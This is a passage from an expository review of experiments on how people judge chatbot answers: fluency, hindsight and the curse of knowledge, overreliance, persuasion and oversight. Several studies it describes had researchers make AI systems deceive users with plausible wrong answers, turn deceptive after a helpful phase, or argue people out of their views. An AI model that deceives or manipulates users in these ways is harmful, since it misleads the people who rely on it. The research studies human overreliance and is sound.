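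The reader should still be 90% sure of A. A study of unknown quality is right 70% of the time on average, whichever result it reports, so the two results cancel. If the reader weighted each study by its new rating, the supporting study would count for more and the reader would end up about 95% sure. The mistake is to use the belief to rate the studies and then use those ratings to strengthen the belief. A person who does this can grow more confident indefinitely, even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

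Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias can also move further apart in their views, so polarisation alone does not prove bias. Two readers could move apart, for example, if they had different background knowledge about what a result meant. To show bias, an experimenter has to know what the participants knew, or set a task to which their beliefs are irrelevant.

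Evans and colleagues set a task in which people should ignore what they already know, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on whether it is true. Chatbot users should do the same when checking whether a cited document supports a claim, since a true claim can have a citation that does not support it. They should use what they know when deciding whether the claim itself is true.

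### Easy and familiar statements

Fluency can also affect whether people believe a statement. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as if guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often, even though the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

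Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues had people read a set of statements and later judge the truth of those and some new ones. Some of the false statements contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. People rated false statements as truer if they had read them before, even when a later test showed that they knew the right answer. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge.

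People who gave a higher rating to the claim that Scotsmen wear saris did not necessarily believe it. Familiarity can also be a useful guide, since people may hear true statements more often than false ones. Fluency misleads when it no longer varies with accuracy, as when a chatbot writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong. Neither experiment compared good prose with bad prose, so applying their results to a chatbot's style assumes that a well-organised paragraph affects readers in the same way as dark ink or repetition.

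### Trying to ignore what one knows

In Fazio's experiment, people failed to use knowledge that would have helped them. The curse of knowledge is the opposite problem, in which people cannot set aside knowledge they should ignore. Much of the research on it began with a 1975 paper on hindsight, which a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which differed for each group. Among English-speaking students, those who read no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across the events and groups, reading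 an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

This increase might be reasonable because, as Fischhoff points out, learning who won a war can teach a reader something about wars of that kind. So he told 80 other students how each event had ended and asked them to answer as if they had not known. They still rated the outcomes they had read an average of 9.2 points higher than students who did not know. He then asked 94 students to guess what uninformed students had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

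Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account of the war mentioned that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group of students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkas had won and 4.3 among those who read no ending.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues (2025), reports no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 when the researchers pooled all the comparisons.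 The paper reporting the other failure has a very similar title and topic, so the two failures may not be independent.

Other studies also provide evidence for hindsight bias. Chen and colleagues replicated a related study from 1977, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes the bias in many different experimental and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

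### Predicting what other people know

Camerer and colleagues tested whether the chance to make money would help people overcome the curse of knowledge. They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies, with earnings up to 1979, and asked them to predict earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They traded an asset that paid the average of the first group's predictions, so they had to ignore the actual earnings to price it well.

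The researchers measured the curse by how far a guess had moved from the uninformed prediction towards the truth, as a share of the distance between the two. If the first group predicted $3 on average and the company earned $4, an informed student who guessed that the first group had said $3.40 would score 0.4. Someone unaffected by the curse would score 0, and someone who thought the truth was obvious to everyone would score 1.

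Informed students who guessed outside the market were biased towards the truth, even though they earned a dollar for each accurate guess. Students who traded in the market showed about half as much bias, partly because the less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids and trades, which the others could learn from. Telling students the correct figure after each guess made no measurable difference, but the comparison included only 13 people with feedback and 19 without, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

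One of the reports illustrates how the curse might work. Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 per share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. A reader who knows the 1980 figure can see that this remark explains nearly all of the rise, and may suppose that anyone would have predicted it, even though a reader without that figure would see the remark as one among many.

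In a better-known demonstration, from her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. Listeners recognised three of the 120 songs tapped (2.5%), according to *Tappers and Listeners*, a short retelling by The Pastor's Workshop. The tappers had expected them to recognise about half. Tappers hear the tune in their heads while listeners hear only knocks. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports a similar problem with writing. In five experiments, people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by e-mail, apparently because they "heard" their own messages in the tone they intended.

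Tullis and Feder (2023), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, found that relying less on their own point of view may not be enough for knowledgeable people to predict what others know. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the right answers and estimated what share of other students would know each answer without studying it. They went through all the questions three times. A separate group of 100 students, who had not studied the answers, got 44% right on average.

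The participants overestimated this figure by 9 points in the first round and by 12 points in the third. They also became slightly worse at telling which questions others would find difficult. The correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. These changes are small, but participants had seen each answer before making their first estimate, so the experiment measured only the effect of learning the answers better.

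In the first round, a student who struggled with a question could infer that others would struggle too. By the third round, students were answering 88% of the questions correctly, so they could infer little from their own performance about which questions were hard. Tullis and Feder concluded from three further experiments that people who have learned the answers lack useful clues about what others know. Getting them to rely less on their own knowledge did not make their estimates more accurate. If this is right, an expert who tries to think like a beginner will estimate what beginners know less accurately than one who watches a few beginners at work.

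### Three predictions for chatbots

The curse of knowledge suggests three predictions about how people judge chatbot answers. Nobody in these experiments judged a chatbot, so the predictions are extrapolations and need to be tested separately.

**An expert may fill the gaps in a vague answer and call it correct.** Suppose a chatbot tells someone diluting a strong acid to "combine the acid and water slowly". A chemist knows to add the acid to the water and may read the instruction that way. A beginner might pour water into the acid, which can make it boil and spit. Fischhoff's relevance ratings support this prediction, because people who knew the outcome found more meaning in the same sentence. But his students were not grading answers, and an expert also knows what a complete answer should contain, so some experts will notice an omission that a beginner would miss. Researchers could test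 this by asking chemists to grade the answer and then watching beginners follow it with harmless liquids.

**A person who has seen the right answer will overestimate how easily others would spot the error.** This case is the closest to the original experiments, in which informed people predicted the judgements of uninformed ones. Suppose that 30% of users notice an error, but a researcher with the answer key thinks that anyone who knew the answer would catch it. With a score of 0.4 on Camerer's measure, the researcher would expect 58% of users to notice it. If Tullis and Feder's results carry over, the researcher would also be a poor judge of which errors are the hardest to catch. Schwartz's mistake in the Mata case probably looks easier to avoid than it was, because readers know from the start that the court decisions were fake.

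**A designer will overestimate how well users understand a caveat.** A designer who writes that a chatbot "may be unreliable on recent events" knows roughly when its training data ends. A user may not know whether an event from last year counts as recent, or that the chatbot could describe it wrongly without any sign of doubt. Newton's tappers and the e-mail writers also overestimated how well others would understand them. Tappers expected listeners to identify half the songs, and listeners identified 2.5%. The gap for caveats should be much smaller, because written words carry far more information than knocks on a table. Reminding designers that users know less than they do may not help much, since warnings have worked poorly against hindsight bias. Showing users the caveat and asking which of their own questions it applies to is more promising.

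## Experiments in which a fluent chatbot gives wrong answers

The older experiments suggest that people will believe plausible, well-presented errors, but they cannot show how often chatbot users do so. Comparing how users respond to an ordinary chatbot's right and wrong answers would not show this either, because chatbots tend to fail on harder questions, which users might have got wrong anyway. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing when the chatbot will be wrong.

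### Reasoning problems with an optional chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of such a problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that appeared beside each of seven problems. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

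In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had one. In the third, everyone had the chatbot for all but one problem. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had solved it. The table shows the share of problems participants solved.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
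| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when its answers were right and lowered accuracy by 14 points when they were wrong. These averages include the nearly half of problems on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot changed answers only where participants consulted it, accuracy on those problems rose by about 46 points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 27 when it was wrong.

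Participants who consulted the chatbot gave its answer as their own 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 on the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. If these ratings are read as percentages, people were overconfident by about 20 points without the chatbot and about 26 with it. In the third experiment, where participants rated each answer separately, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

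In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, this time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of problems when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The limit did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong answers, which they did 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it.

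Payment and feedback helped more, raising the share of wrong chatbot answers that participants rejected from 20% to 42% in the third experiment. Even so, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered these participants' accuracy by 19 points, compared with 12 points for those without payment or feedback. The drop was larger because they solved more problems correctly on their own, which left more correct answers that the chatbot could lead them to change.

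### Why one figure is 80% and another 73%

Shaw and Nave report that people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% across all the experiments. The pooled figure includes the participants given payment and feedback, who accepted only 57.9% of the wrong answers.

Both figures count only the problems on which participants consulted the chatbot. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports the 80% figure without stating this condition. In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the problems for which it had a wrong answer, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of all such problems.

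Some people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answers must already have believed them, as Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT about a case he took to be genuine. The chatbot's errors were ones that people tend to make unaided, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. Shaw and Nave call acceptance of a wrong answer "cognitive surrender", meaning that the person adopted the chatbot's output with little scrutiny. But their count doesn't distinguish people who did not check from people who checked and made the same mistake. The differences in accuracy are better evidence of the chatbot's effect.

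### Fewer people say "I don't know"

It is often sensible to leave a hard question unanswered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people still do this when a chatbot offers an answer, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

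In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The researchers did not report accuracy for the first two.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
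| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The share of people who declined to answer fell to almost nothing in all five experiments, including the fourth, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. The largest fall, which The Next Web put in its summary, was from 44% to 3%. The lowest starting share was 17%, in the experiment that also asked people how confident they were. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that this question encouraged guessing.

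Among unpaid participants, the share of correct answers fell from about 27% without the AI to 9% with it. That share should not have fallen if the AI had only led people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, so many people must have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they would have got right by themselves. Average confidence, which only the second experiment measured, was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

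Payment reduced these effects but did not remove them. Under the payment rule, answering made sense only for participants who thought they were more likely than not to be right. In the third experiment, paid participants without the AI gave 27 right answers and 32 wrong ones per 100 questions, losing about half a cent per question. Those with the AI gave 16 right answers and 76 wrong ones, losing about 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over six questions, close to the 30 pence they received for taking part.

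Payment raised people's willingness to decline by similar amounts with and without the AI, although the researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect. Payment also made people consult the AI less often. In the third experiment, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 out of six questions with payment and 5.3 without.

### An assistant that turns deceptive

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people to find facts in online videos about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the Titan submarine disaster. Each person answered three questions in each of three rounds. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning,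 gave plausible wrong answers in the third. This group could get used to a good assistant first, whereas in the film experiments the AI was unreliable from the first question.

In that third round, participants who had not watched the part of the video containing the answer were right only about 20% of the time, around 30 percentage points below people who had neither watched it nor had an assistant. Among participants who had watched the relevant part, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 9 points for short videos and 5 points for long ones. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether participants had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none.

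The pattern suggests that people who had watched the relevant part of the video mostly kept to what they had seen when the assistant disagreed, though they chose whether to watch and may have been more careful in other ways too. In the deceptive round, participants gave 45% of their answers about short videos and 60% of those about long ones without watching the relevant part.

### Whether fluency is the cause

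All of these chatbots wrote fluently, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have rejected the same errors in clumsier prose. Testing the effect of fluency requires keeping the claim the same and varying its presentation.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people that came close to testing how people judge a fluent chatbot's wrong answers. Participants received the same information as an encyclopedia entry, as a chatbot's answer that appeared gradually on screen, or as speech from a voice assistant. Half of the texts contained errors, some of which people could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one text advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises to avoid being noticed.

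People were worse at telling accurate texts from faulty ones when they heard them from a voice assistant than when they read them in an encyclopedia. The evidence for a difference between typed chatbot answers and the encyclopedia was weaker, as the difference was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.21) but was in the second (p = 0.03). Removing the brand names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference.

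Ease of reading does not explain these results. Participants found the chatbot's answer and the encyclopedia entry about equally easy to understand, and the voice version harder. The conversational versions gave them a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being. In the first experiment, they rated this sense at 3.7 out of 7 for the typed answer and 2.5 for the encyclopedia entry. People may carry over habits from human conversation, in which they normally assume that the other person is trying to tell the truth. But the researchers did not vary the sense of an intelligent being separately, so it may have accompanied the effect without causing it.

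Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar pattern in Poland. They showed 405 people the same four health texts as a news article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. On a scale from 1 to 5, the false texts scored 2.17 for credibility as an article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. The format had no significant effect on the true texts, which scored between 3.09 and 3.20. The effect on the false texts was larger for the forum than for ChatGPT, so it cannot be unique to machines. The formats also differed in more than conversational style, since the article had a photograph and the forum showed a username that suggested medical expertise. Only two of the texts were false, so one unusual text could have affected the result considerably.

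A chatbot's explanation may also persuade people by what it says, regardless of how well it is written. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Half of them saw only the verdict, while the others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early large language model. The right and wrong explanations did not differ significantly in length, reading level, emotional tone or subjectivity.

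A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. Fluent prose can explain almost none of the verdict's effect, because a verdict could be as short as "This is TRUE". The explanations' added effect may not be due to fluency alone, because they also supplied new claims that a reader might reasonably take as evidence, such as a bus tour that supposedly confirmed a false headline about Planned Parenthood.

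Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations moved belief in false headlines 0.35 points less when the verdict did not follow logically from them. This suggests people pay some attention to the reasoning. However, each headline had only one wrong explanation, so the comparison is between different headlines, and the headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe.

People who notice a chatbot's bad reasoning may still not find the right answer. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered correctly 67% of the time when a chatbot called Theta was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. Inconsistencies in Theta's explanations made participants less confident but had no reliable effect on their accuracy.

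These experiments suggest that fluency has less effect on whether people accept wrong answers than is often assumed. A conversational format can make errors harder to notice, and explanations can make them more persuasive, but people also accept wrong answers given without an explanation. None of the experiments compared well-written and badly written versions of the same chatbot answer, which would test the effect of fluency directly.

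### Whether it was a mistake to defer

Deferring to the chatbot may have been sensible even when its answer was wrong. The chatbot was wrong about half of the reasoning problems and nearly all of the film questions, but people who use chatbots every day have probably learned to expect far fewer errors. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer and expects the chatbot to be right 90% of the time should switch when the chatbot disagrees. On such questions, this person will accept every wrong answer the chatbot gives without making any mistake in reasoning.

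Suppose a participant in the video experiment began, like the user in an earlier example, with even odds that the assistant was good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). Confirming six correct answers in the first two rounds would multiply the odds that it was good by 34, so the participant would be 97% sure of this by the third round. The researchers had taught participants to trust the assistant and then changed it without telling them.

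The participants' expectations of the film AI may also have been reasonable. People without it got about 27% of the questions right, so even a modestly accurate AI would have been worth following. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

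Shaw and Nave's results suggest that deferring to the chatbot helped participants on average. The chatbot was right about half the time, so participants who could use it solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for those who could not. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, access to it would improve their accuracy whenever it was right more than 36% of the time. On the same assumption, they would solve 67% of the problems with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time.

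But expectations alone cannot easily explain the effects of payment. People do not learn how reliable the AI is from being paid for right answers. Yet in the fourth film experiment, where everyone in the AI groups saw its answer automatically, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. Some unpaid participants had therefore accepted errors that they could have avoided with more effort. That may be reasonable when nothing is at stake, but it shows that they had not used all their knowledge.

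The reasoning problems provide stronger evidence, although payment and feedback came together there and the feedback revealed that the chatbot was often wrong. Participants with payment and feedback accepted more of the right answers they saw (92% instead of 88%) and fewer of the wrong ones (58% instead of 80%), and their discrimination score was higher (0.67 instead of 0.54). If they had learned only that the chatbot was often wrong, they should have become more suspicious of all its answers, including the right ones. Participants could check the chatbot's arithmetic, but many did not do so without payment and feedback.

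Differences between people also suggest that many users trust every answer to the same degree. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, whether the chatbot was right had a larger effect on accuracy among people who trusted AI more. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when its answers were correct and less accurate when they were incorrect.

### Chatbots with ordinary error rates

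Experiments that neither add nor remove chatbot errors show how this kind of trust harms or helps users in more normal conditions. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four political topics, such as immigration or climate change. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and others used a search engine. Before and after the research, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics.

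Researching the statements increased belief in the true ones and reduced belief in the false ones, by about the same amount with a chatbot as with search. The estimated difference in learning was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide enough that chatbots could have been about a third less effective than search or about 50% more effective. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search users. In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic did not measurably change the result.

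This is good evidence that ordinary chatbots do not mislead people more than web searches do on well-covered political topics. It does not contradict the experiments with planted errors, because people can learn a good deal from a chatbot that is usually right while still accepting most of its occasional mistakes. Luettgau and colleagues did not measure how often participants caught a mistake.

People may even trust a chatbot too little when it is very accurate. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, examined when help from an AI makes decisions better or worse. In their formal model, an AI can harm a person's accuracy if both rely on the same evidence and the person takes the AI's agreement as independent support, which counts the shared evidence twice. A stronger AI can then do more harm than a weaker one. If the person ignores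 the overlap completely, an AI can leave them worse off than working alone only when the overlap exceeds

1 − β/2,

where the overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β is the weight that the person gives to the AI, with 1 meaning no discount.

Kong and colleagues compared the model with data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). They analysed data covering 315 people and 389 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. With β estimated at 0.285, the model predicts harm only if the overlap is above 0.86. The estimated overlap was far lower, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama.

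GPT-4o alone got 88.4% of the questions right, while people using it got 85.1%. The loss came from rejecting good advice. When GPT-4o disagreed with their first answer, people adopted its answer 70% of the time. A rule based on their stated confidence and GPT-4o's accuracy on each question would have adopted it 92% of the time and reached 87.7% accuracy. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than people, probably because they could read the model's reasoning, which the rule didn't take into account.

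Kong and colleagues conclude that people gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because it uses the model's measured success rate over up to 50 attempts at each question. The participants saw only one response and could not tell how often the model answered that question correctly.

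## Experiments that measure what users believed beforehand

If someone accepts a chatbot's wrong answer, the chatbot may have misled them, or they may already have held the same mistaken belief. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking people for their own answer, and how sure they are of it, before showing them the chatbot's. Some researchers also measure what people expect of the chatbot, or tell them what to expect. When a chatbot contradicts a user who is sure of their own answer but also has high expectations of the chatbot, the user has reason both to reject its answer and to accept it.

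### Changes too small to reverse a verdict

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people in the United States judge 24 statements on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100% (certainly true, or complete agreement). Participants set the slider, read an AI-generated reply and set it again. Half of the statements were factual, such as one about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and half were opinions. On the opinions, the AI was equally likely to support or oppose the participant's first view.

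A confidence slider records changes in belief that a true-or-false question misses. Someone whose confidence in a claim drops from 90% to 60% after the AI calls it false would still answer "true", but their odds have fallen by a factor of 6. A source that is right 80% of the time justifies only a factor of 4.

The replies varied in detail (the number of sources, facts and statistics) and in tone, from hedged ("might", "possibly") to definite ("clearly", "without a doubt"). Beliefs changed most after detailed replies in a moderately confident tone. Very confident replies also moved people towards the AI's position but led fewer of them to switch sides, so counting only switches would have underestimated their effect. The amount of change also depended on how strong participants' first beliefs were and whether they thought the AI agreed with them.

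Participants also moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, and more often when it sounded unsure. Wu and colleagues had asked them which side they thought the AI was on, and many of those who moved away had its position wrong. Researchers therefore need to check that people noticed a chatbot's contradiction before concluding that it made them more stubborn.

Participants could not set the slider to 50%, so those with no opinion had to pick a side. Someone who moved from 51% to 49% would count as having switched, although their belief had barely changed. This probably inflates the number of switches among people who knew little about a statement.

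### Leading questions

Prior beliefs also affect what people ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) studied this in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, soon after the first chatbots with web search appeared. They asked 115 people for their views on a controversial topic, such as universal health care or student debt relief in the United States, then had them research it for a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot that answered from retrieved documents, with or without links to its sources. For each topic, every system drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

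People who used a chatbot asked questions that leaned more towards their existing view than people who used a search engine did. For example, a supporter of universal health care might type "universal health care costs" into a search engine but ask a chatbot how universal health care saves money. The search could bring up articles on either side, while the question to the chatbot invites an answer on only one. Even if the chatbot isn't sycophantic, a truthful reply to a leading question can leave out the evidence for the other side.

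The two kinds of system differed in how they found information as well as in conversational style. The search engine matched words approximately and returned articles regardless of the stance they took, while the chatbot looked for passages close in meaning to the question. A leading question to the chatbot could therefore have produced a one-sided answer, which could have prompted another leading question. The experiment cannot separate this feedback from people's tendency to phrase questions differently in conversation. The distinction may not matter much for users of real systems that combine conversation with search by meaning.

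In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues slanted the chatbot towards or against the user's view. People asked even more one-sided questions when the chatbot reinforced their view. The topics were matters of policy, so neither experiment can show whether one-sided questions led people to accept wrong answers.

### Disagreement from a machine and from a person

People sometimes resist a chatbot that contradicts them even when they would do better to accept its answer, as in the multiple-choice data that Kong and colleagues analysed. But they may resist a chatbot less than they would resist a person who made the same argument.

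*How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* reports four preregistered studies in which 2,061 people read messages that went against their views on potentially polarising issues. People were more receptive to the messages when they came from an AI than when they came from a human. They thought the AI was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. A person can expect a chatbot to have no stake in a dispute without expecting it to be well informed or usually right.

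*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants talked to an AI that was instructed to change their minds. The AI introduced itself as either an AI or a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who thought they were talking to a person. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position, and the AI persuaded them more. They apparently expected that an AI could not change its mind, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, which makes them harder to persuade.

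Two variations support this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI lost some of its advantage. The same happened when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. In a third variation, participants received a message that they could not answer, and the AI was no longer more persuasive than a person.

The last result is hard to reconcile with the four studies in which people were more open to messages from an AI, possibly because those studies mainly measured receptiveness and found only preliminary evidence that attitudes changed. Participants might think a message was fair and informative without changing their opinion, just as readers of the capital punishment studies called evidence weak but still shifted their opinion towards it. Neither set of experiments compares an AI that agrees with participants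 to one that disagrees, so neither shows how much less weight people give an answer because it contradicts them.

### A model that is right most of the time

Recchia and colleagues studied what happens when people have weak beliefs of their own and high expectations of the machine. Their study was about scalable oversight, or how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a probability for each, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again.

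In the instructions, the researchers told participants that the assistant was right most of the time, but not always. They also explained how to cross-examine it, for instance by clearing the conversation and rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changed. Before the experiment, the researchers had asked the model each question directly and recorded its answer. They chose each participant's four questions so that the model had answered three of them correctly.

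Before the conversation, participants gave the model's answer a probability of 0.53, without knowing what it was. Afterwards they gave it 0.81, which raised the odds by a factor of about 3.8. A source that is right 75% of the time justifies a factor of 3, which would have taken them to 0.77. On average, participants trusted the model only slightly more than its accuracy justified, even though they had no exact figure for it.

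Yet they used the model's help poorly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always giving its answer. The reported figures are enough to work out roughly where this four-point gap arose.

| Model's own answer | Participant finally right | Participant finally wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | about 473 | about 103 | 576 |
| Wrong | 72 | 120 | 192 |
| Total | about 545 | about 223 | 768 |

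Participants gained 72 right answers and lost about 103 compared with someone who always followed the model. They were wrong on 62% of the questions the model got wrong and about 18% of those it got right, counting a final verdict of exactly 50:50 as wrong. They scored about 0.60 on the measure of discrimination used earlier, slightly above the 0.56 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where people had received no lessons in cross-examination.

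Even that score slightly overstates how well participants caught the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants ended up right although the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer this time, so participants only had to believe it. In 4, participants seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and in 8 more they had looked the answer up elsewhere, already known it or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. Questioning the model therefore exposed its mistake in about a fifth of the 192 cases. Some of the 103 losses may likewise have occurred because the model argued for the wrong answer after giving the right one beforehand.

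Half of the participants knew they could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their questioning became 10 percentage points more accurate. Knowing this made no significant difference. The incentive was odd because it rewarded participants for a method that another system could copy, rather than for right answers. Nobody earned the bonus, but one participant with unusually long conversations came close, with transcripts that raised the imitating model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers suspect that the length of the conversations had given the model more chances to correct itself.

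### Reading the case for both answers

Before talking to the model, half of the participants in this experiment also read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. The idea comes from older research on confirmation bias, which suggests that people judge evidence more fairly after considering the opposite possibility.

The arguments made people more cautious. Among those who read them, the odds shifted towards the model's answer by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5.0 among those who did not. Readers of the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. Only the group without arguments scored significantly below the model's 75%, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved from first answer to last.

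However, the probabilities they gave were less accurate with the arguments (a Brier score of 0.376) than without them (0.329). The Brier score is based on the squared gap between each stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower scores are better. The researchers treat it as a measure of calibration, though it also depends on discrimination.

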